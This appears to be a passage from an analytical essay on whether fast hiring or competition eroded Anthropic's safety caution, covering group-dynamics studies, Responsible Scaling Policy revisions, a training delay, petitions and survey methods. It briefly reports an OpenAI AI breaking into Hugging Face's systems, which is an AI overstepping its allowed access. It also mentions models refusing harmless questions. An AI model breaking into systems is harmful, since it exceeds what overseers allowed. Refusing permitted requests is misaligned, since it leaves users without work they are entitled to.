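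Even sincere objections often have no effect. Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine (2004) gave three-person teams a simulated air-surveillance task. Some teams chose their own strategy and others were assigned one. After each team had succeeded or failed, the researchers replaced one member with an accomplice posing as a newcomer, who suggested a different strategy. Teams were more likely to adopt it if they had failed, and also if their old strategy had been assigned. A 2013 review by Floor Rink and colleagues, covering 50 years of research, found that groups fairly rarely use what newcomers know.

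Anthropic is in the worst position on both counts, because its founders chose their own strategy and that strategy has made the company worth more than a trillion dollars. If a lab behaves like those teams, a recruit who thinks the whole approach is mistaken is unlikely to be heard until something goes badly wrong.

### Is Anthropic insular?

Karen Hao makes the broadest charge of insularity in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*. Hao writes that effective altruists in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived, partied and dated among themselves, and that a movement that prized independent thinking was becoming dogmatic. Money drew more people in, as funding for the movement's AI safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, more than twice the average of the previous seven years. The growing community supplied recruits to Anthropic and to OpenAI's safety teams.

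Many people dropped the effective altruist label after November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and ruined Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's star donor. Hao says the social networks, values and jargon survived. Counting the employees who still call themselves effective altruists would therefore understate how much of Anthropic comes from this community.

Hao is describing a social scene, though, not Anthropic's meetings. OpenAI's safety researchers came from the same scene and spent years disagreeing with their colleagues, so its members can clearly dissent when they are outnumbered. It is harder to say how well they dissent when nearly everyone around them agrees.

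Palazzolo writes in *The Cult of Anthropic* that Anthropic's staff may be the most ideologically devoted of any model developer's, and that some researchers call them "cultish". One possible reason is Dario Amodei's regular talks to the company, known as Dario Vision Quests, a name Amodei told Fortune he tried to resist at first. The name sounds more like an office joke than a creed. People can be devoted to a correct belief as well as a false one, so calling the staff "cultish" doesn't identify any mistake.

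The journalist Rowland Manthorpe came away from interviews at Anthropic convinced that its warnings of doom are sincere. He writes in *Notes on Anthropic* that they start at the top and that people repeat them throughout the company. After an interview about AI misleading people, the researcher Miles McCain mentioned a former professor who expected AI to make advice dramatically better. Manthorpe replied that McCain should have said that in the interview. This is a small example, and McCain may simply have kept to the interview's subject.

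Ivan Vendrov's memoir gives evidence of both openness and conformity. Vendrov found the leaders very responsive to criticism, but doubted that Anthropic's approach to alignment would keep working as models grew. He could not win any of the arguments, reminded himself that he tended to like his own grand theories too much, and suppressed his doubts. When he complained that he wasn't getting to work on what he believed in, his manager told him to work longer hours so that he could do that as well.

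Vendrov's experience shows how a lab can welcome debate and still lose a minority view. Nobody silenced him, and he may have been wrong. But if the best arguer wins, a newcomer with a hunch will usually lose to brilliant colleagues who have had years to practice arguing their side.

One question that kept Vendrov awake came from outside the lab, when a stranger on Twitter asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the personality of a traumatized bureaucrat. Vendrov thought the answer was obvious to insiders, since corporate customers and governments wanted exactly that, but he seems not to have found it disturbing until then. A recruit from OpenAI might not have asked, because both labs had made the same choice.

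More recently, Evan Hubinger and another current employee publicly backed Coxon, which few companies would tolerate. But according to Fortune (2026), Hubinger said that people at Anthropic, including the founders, earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. The culture would face a harder test if an employee said publicly that Anthropic exaggerates the danger.

The hiring process may turn away some frank outsiders. According to Mills, every candidate has a culture interview with an employee whom colleagues have nominated for the task. One applicant wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Other candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies, so the interview may also admit outsiders who have learned to keep their views to themselves.

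### Two beliefs an outsider might challenge

A safety-focused lab could be wrong in at least two ways. It might exaggerate the danger of AI, or it might wrongly believe that safety requires it to lead the AI race. Neither error has been proven, and a recruit who challenges one may well strengthen the other.

One source of exaggeration could be the way effective altruists compare problems. Hao explains that they multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. If AI has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is eight million lives. If the chance is ten times smaller, the expected loss is still 800,000 lives, which is enough to justify a career working on the problem. The arithmetic is reasonable, but people who use this method can become less curious about whether the probability is right, since almost any number leads to the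 same conclusion. An outsider might ask how they estimated it.

The founders know about this risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way and complains that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024. Worry about AI also extends beyond Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the company joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other rivals in a petition for tools to slow frontier AI deliberately. This is some evidence that the fear is well founded, but it is weaker than the number suggests. Online safety forums had for years encouraged their members to take jobs at these labs, so some of the employees who signed may have held the fear before they were hired.

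According to Fortune, the belief that Anthropic must lead rests on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely and should build it first. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" in a list of criticisms.

Amodei replied to Calvin in October 2026, and Mowshowitz reproduces the reply. Amodei accepted that Anthropic had made some mistakes and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of its size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology. But he still argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively from the frontier.

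He may be right, but this belief is hard to correct from inside the company, partly because people tend to judge themselves by their intentions and their rivals by their products. If the company is ahead, its strategy seems to be working, and if it falls behind, that seems like a reason to hurry.

These are guesses about how different recruits would respond:

| Recruit | "We exaggerate the danger" | "We don't have to lead" |
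|---|---|---|
| Weapons or biology specialist | could show it for a particular hazard | has little reason to raise it |
| Product manager or salesperson | likely to say it when customers complain | unlikely to say it, since a lead helps sales |
| Researcher from a rival lab | might say it | could say it if the rival was more careful than Anthropic assumes |
| Safety researcher who favors a slowdown | unlikely to say it | very likely to say it |
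| Arms control specialist | might say it | may know of earlier races that rested on mistakes |

The missile gap was one such race, in which many American politicians and Air Force officers in the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead.

The people most likely to tell Anthropic that it doesn't have to lead come largely from the AI safety community, which the company is said to be too close to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. These researchers share Anthropic's fear of AI but reject its strategy. If Anthropic hired product managers from Google or Meta instead of people from this community, its staff would have more varied backgrounds but might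 be even surer that the company had to stay in front.

Hiring people who want to speed up AI might not help either. Hao argues that they and the people who fear AI both treat AGI as more or less inevitable, and both claim the moral authority to control its development. The two groups could disagree about danger without questioning these shared beliefs.

### Weapons analysts and salespeople

In July 2026 Anthropic was advertising for "enforcement analysts" to stop people from using its models to build weapons, run scams or commit cybercrimes. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes separate posts for radiological and nuclear harms, chemicals and explosives, and financial fraud. The pay was in the mid to upper $200,000s. Anthropic wanted people who had practical expertise in fields such as biology and explosives and could think like an attacker, rather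 than programmers.

These specialists are probably the best example of outsiders who know things the lab doesn't. A machine learning researcher may see an alarming chemical name in a model's answer and want to block it. A chemist might know that the answer is in every undergraduate textbook, and that the filter lets through a dull question about equipment that covers the hard part of making the weapon. Knowing this would make the lab worry less about the first request and more about the second, which is more useful than raising or lowering its caution overall.

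Anthropic is likely to listen to the specialists it hires on dangers such as nuclear harm, since it hired them for their advice. But it hired them because it already believed in these dangers, so they are unlikely to tell it that the whole category is overblown. A specialist who found nothing to worry about would also be arguing that their own job was unnecessary. Those who work as enforcement analysts mostly apply a policy and don't decide whether to train a bigger model next year.

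Product and sales staff hear from people such as a hospital employee whose harmless question about a virus the model refused to answer, or a customer who left because of such a refusal. Safety researchers may never meet these people, so they can underestimate the drawbacks of their precautions. But a salesperson who loses a commission over a refusal has a reason to call the filter excessive whether or not it is.

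A lab could get more from both groups by having them look at the same cases. If a salesperson brings 50 refused requests and a biologist judges which were dangerous, the lab can learn something even if neither is neutral about safety in general.

### Different backgrounds, the same stock

A biologist, a former Google engineer and a salesperson may disagree about a great deal because their careers shape their judgment differently. But if all three hold Anthropic stock, they all get richer when the company grows. That biases them in the same direction, and the lab can't remove the bias by consulting more of its own employees.

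Employees with stock have a financial reason to ask whether AI's dangers are exaggerated, because a lab that worries less can release more. They have no such reason to question whether Anthropic must stay ahead, since that belief implies that what makes them rich is also good for the world. The belief could still be true, but the company should expect its own staff to be bad at noticing if it isn't.

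A few reviewers with fixed salaries and no stock would be more independent than another thousand employees from a wider range of firms. Outside assessors, like the four organizations that OpenAI let in, avoid the problem of stock but depend on the lab for access, so they have to worry about being invited back.

### The case for agreeing

There is a serious argument that a careful lab needs people who think alike. Suppose a lab has promised not to release a model that fails a certain test. The promise matters most on the day a rival has just launched something better, the result is borderline, and a persuasive colleague wants an exception. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone talks the lab out of its rule at each launch, the chance that it gives way at least once in 20 launches is

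1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A steady supply of newcomers who see no point in the rule would raise the 5 percent. People who all care about the rule can also defend it without waiting for instructions. The organizational theorist Karl Weick made a similar argument in 1987 about organizations where a small mistake can kill people, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. He argued that people who share basic assumptions can make decisions on their own and still act consistently.

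Shared purpose has commercial benefits too. A column on ArcaMax credits Anthropic's mission-obsessed culture with helping it to outdo Microsoft (228,000 employees) and Google (183,000). This supports the case for unity but doesn't show that unity makes a company more cautious, since a united company can also do reckless things faster.

People who are firm about principles risk becoming just as firm about facts. Axios reports that when the White House flagged a security vulnerability in the summer of 2026, Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government responded with export controls that kept two of the company's models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic may have been right about the vulnerability, but Axios lists insistence on being right among the qualities that both isolated the company and helped it take the lead.

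The two sides are easier to reconcile if a lab asks for agreement on some things and disagreement on others. Everyone could accept that a failed test stops a launch, that certain people can call a halt, and that nobody is punished for reporting bad news. They could still argue about how likely a disaster is, whether the test measures anything useful, and whether the company needs to be ahead of its competitors. Researchers who study safety often tell a story about a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation. The crew's agreement on how to treat bad news made it easier for the sailor to report the loss.

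The teams in Choi and Levine's study became open to a newcomer's suggestion once they had failed, but a lab worried about catastrophe can't safely wait for a failure. It could write down in advance what would count as its strategy failing, such as rivals no longer copying its safety measures or the lab repeatedly shortening its tests to stay ahead. A recruit who later said the strategy wasn't working could then point to the founders' own standard.

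Most newcomers adapt within about a year, and in March's simulation an organization learned most from people who had not yet adopted its beliefs. A lab could therefore ask recruits in their first month to write down what seems wrong to them, keep the answers from their managers, and check a year later which complaints had proved right and which the recruits had simply stopped making.

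## Hiring or competition: separating the causes

A lab that triples in size in a year usually changes in other ways too. It gains customers, raises more money and sees rivals release better models, and any of these could make its leaders less willing to wait. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing. A company with commitments that large would find a long pause painful even if it had never hired anyone from Google or Meta.

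### Who decides to hire the salespeople

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the labs' public career pages in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related work had grown from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up only 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The companies had decided they needed many more salespeople before those salespeople arrived. If a lab then becomes more eager to please customers, an outsider may conclude that the new staff changed its attitude, when the change in attitude may have led to the hiring.

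Hiring and competition can also strengthen each other. For example, a founder who decides to grow might hire a head of sales, who then makes a good case for growing faster. This makes OpenAI's turn to advertising hard to interpret. Job listings can't separate the two causes either, because one listing may lead to ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson point out.

### The pause that Anthropic gave up

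Anthropic is a good place to look for the influence of newcomers because the same founders have always run it. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and they weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

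Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The US government had also come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

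This is the competition explanation, and new employees play no part in it. But a company is unlikely to announce that its sales staff disliked the old rules, so the official reasons don't rule out their influence.

A fairly recent recruit did lead the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who had joined full-time 13 months earlier, takes "significant responsibility" for the new version and says he had pushed for it for about a year. He was hardly an outsider, since he had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and is married to Daniela Amodei. He writes that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal. His case shows that a newcomer with authority can change a lab's rules, but it doesn't show that he brought the idea from a less cautious employer.

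Karnofsky's account allows for some influence from ordinary employees. Protecting models against misuse took help from many departments, where people had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. He worried that people who found a rule unreasonable would follow its letter and ignore its spirit, or turn against safety rules altogether. Hiring thousands of people who weren't there for the original arguments could make this worse, but he does not say that newer staff resisted more than older staff.

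Employees had no vote on the change. Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the rules, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that elects most of its members. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' special voting share just before the stock offering and had not yet done so in February, so Dario Amodei's power over the policy then came from his job as chief executive.

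It is also unclear how much caution Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that it kept its existing safeguards and that the old pledge had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". The policy's second version, in October 2024, extended it to cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had begun loosening the pledge 16 months before dropping it, when the company was much smaller. Williams and Freund still think the latest change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

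Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals do. The first is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe. The second is when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched.

Nolan reports that the dispute with the Pentagon peaked in the same month, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Karnofsky had been pushing for the policy change long before then, so the dispute probably did not cause it. Anthropic's refusal to give way also makes it harder to argue that the company had simply stopped caring about risk.

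### The training run that Anthropic delayed

Nine months later, Anthropic made a more cautious decision. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, according to the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

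The delay may not have slowed Anthropic much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs. Checking this would require the company's schedule from before the decision, which only Anthropic has.

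Anthropic had kept hiring quickly in the meantime. If newcomers steadily wore down its caution, we would not expect it to become more willing to wait. Competition can explain both decisions more easily, because a company loses less ground by waiting when a rival has slowed down too. OpenAI had paused its own training that summer after its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But competition is a suspiciously flexible explanation, since people would also have blamed it if Anthropic had rushed. To test it fairly, someone would have to say in advance how large a lead would make the company wait.

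Public pressure may also have contributed. By early September, Jacob Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Recruits could even have made Anthropic more cautious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If so, its leaders have a practical reason to keep such practices, because abandoning them would make hiring harder. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention these practices because they need to seem a good cultural fit. In a September post quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic also mentioned that many of its current employees had signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of AI.

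### Four patterns that would help

Better evidence would come from comparing employees, teams, dates and departures:

| What to compare | If newcomers weakened caution | If competition did | Public data | Data only the lab has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes by date of entry | later recruits arrive less cautious | everyone becomes less cautious after a rival's advance | signatures on open letters | staff surveys by cohort |
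| Teams with many and few newcomers | caution falls first where newcomers are concentrated | caution falls first in teams with the closest rivals | career profiles | launch records, internal messages |
| Timing of policy changes | rules loosen after a hiring wave | rules loosen after a rival's release | policy changelogs, job ads | drafts, minutes, exact start dates |
| Views of people who leave | they describe a change in their colleagues | they describe pressure to keep up | resignation letters | exit interviews, earlier survey answers |

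A single staff survey could not show whether recent recruits care less about risk or just haven't learned the lab's norms yet. Suppose people hired in 2023 would delay 70 of 100 doubtful launches and those hired in 2026 would delay 50. The lab asks both groups again a year later. If the newer group would now delay 60 and the older group still 70, the newcomers are learning the lab's norms. If both groups would delay ten fewer than before, something has probably affected the whole company. Wilmers and colleagues have already followed Anthropic's employees over time to study their output.

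No lab appears to have published a survey in 2025 or 2026 that reports staff views by length of service or former employer. The closest evidence is RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which analyzed 3,718 answers to a question about what worried AI researchers most. About 3 percent mentioned existential risk, with similar shares in universities and industry. Qureshi describes the writer Jasmine Sun's long interviews with researchers at frontier labs, who acknowledged the risks but kept building. The interviews were off the record, so nobody else can sort the answers by when people joined.

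Open letters name more people but give less detail about each one. Fortune (2026) reported that the July 2026 petition asked the US government for help with tools to slow AI. The copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Those two groups equal about a tenth of the staff Anthropic had two months later and about 7 percent of OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's signers included salespeople and a recruiter, so some commercial staff worry about AI too.

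The list doesn't include the signers' start dates. A researcher could look up the 867 named signers on career sites, but not the 267 anonymous ones. The results would still need careful interpretation, because someone may want the government to slow every lab down but oppose a delay at their own.

Career profiles can also show which teams took in the most newcomers, where people name their team. A researcher would need internal records to find out whether those teams behaved differently. Anthropic's policy requires it to document reports of possible rule-breaking, and the company plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work. Karnofsky mentions customers who ask for exemptions from safety filters, so the company could check whether teams with many newcomers grant these exemptions more often.

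Internal messages would be harder to use than they were in the earlier email study. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic did six hours of interactive work for every hour employees worked. The agents also take part in Slack chats. A researcher would have to remove what Claude wrote, or two employees might seem to share a culture only because they use the same model.

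Policy dates are easy to find but hard to interpret. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, four of them by May 2025 and five between February and July 2026. Headcount grew over the same period, but so did revenue and the models' abilities, and any two things that grow together will look related. The rules may also change long after people's behavior does. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raises the possibility that the company was relying on its own judgment before it gave up hard commitments in February 2026. If so, that is the wrong date to compare with a hiring wave.

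The reasons people have given for leaving Anthropic mostly support the competition explanation. Coxon and Zarkesh blamed the race and the company's strategy, not careless new colleagues. The reasons of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who quit two weeks before the policy change, are less clear. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes Sharma on constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", which could have come from managers, new colleagues or the race. Former employees may also be too polite to criticize the people they worked with, though they have some freedom to speak because Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns.

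Career data cover far more departures than resignation letters do, but they don't record why people left. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that nearly 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. Some may have wanted a more careful employer, and others stock in a faster-growing company.

### Two teams before and after a hiring wave

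Comparing teams could separate the influence of newcomers from a change that affects everyone. For example, a coding team and a science team at the same lab might each have 40 people and an average caution score of 0.80. The coding team then takes on 40 newcomers, and the science team none. Over the next year, a rival's success lowers everyone's score by 0.10, and the newcomers' influence lowers the original coding team members' scores by another 0.05.

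The lab surveys only the original staff, so the newcomers' own views don't count. It then calculates

effect of newcomers = (coding after − coding before) − (science after − science before)

If nobody leaves, this gives (0.65 − 0.80) − (0.70 − 0.80) = −0.05, which is correct. Suppose instead that the ten most cautious people on the coding team, who averaged 0.95 before the wave, leave as the newcomers arrive.

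| The ten most cautious coders | Original coding staff, after | Science team, after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| leave the lab | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| move to the science team | 0.60 | 0.73 | −0.13 |

Selective exit doubles the estimate, even though the newcomers influence each person who stayed by the same amount. The error is larger still if the cautious coders transfer to the science team, because they also raise that team's average. If the newcomers drove those ten people away, −0.10 is a fair measure of how hiring changed the original group, but it greatly overstates how much anyone's views changed.

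The lab can correct this by tracking the same people over time. The 30 coders who stayed averaged 0.75 before the wave and 0.60 after it, a fall of 0.15. Subtracting the science team's fall of 0.10 leaves the correct answer, 0.05. A completely anonymous survey can't match each person's earlier and later answers, so an outside firm might have to hold the codes that link them. Even then, the people who stayed may have been easier to influence than those who left.

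A harder problem is that managers don't assign newcomers at random. They may send most of them to the coding team because a rival is close to overtaking it. If that rival lowered the coding team's scores by 0.15 and the science team's by only 0.10, the calculation would again give −0.05, even if the newcomers had influenced nobody. Several surveys from before the wave would show whether the coding team was already becoming less cautious. It would be even better to study a case where chance decided who worked with whom, for example if a lab bought a startup and seated its engineers wherever there were free desks.
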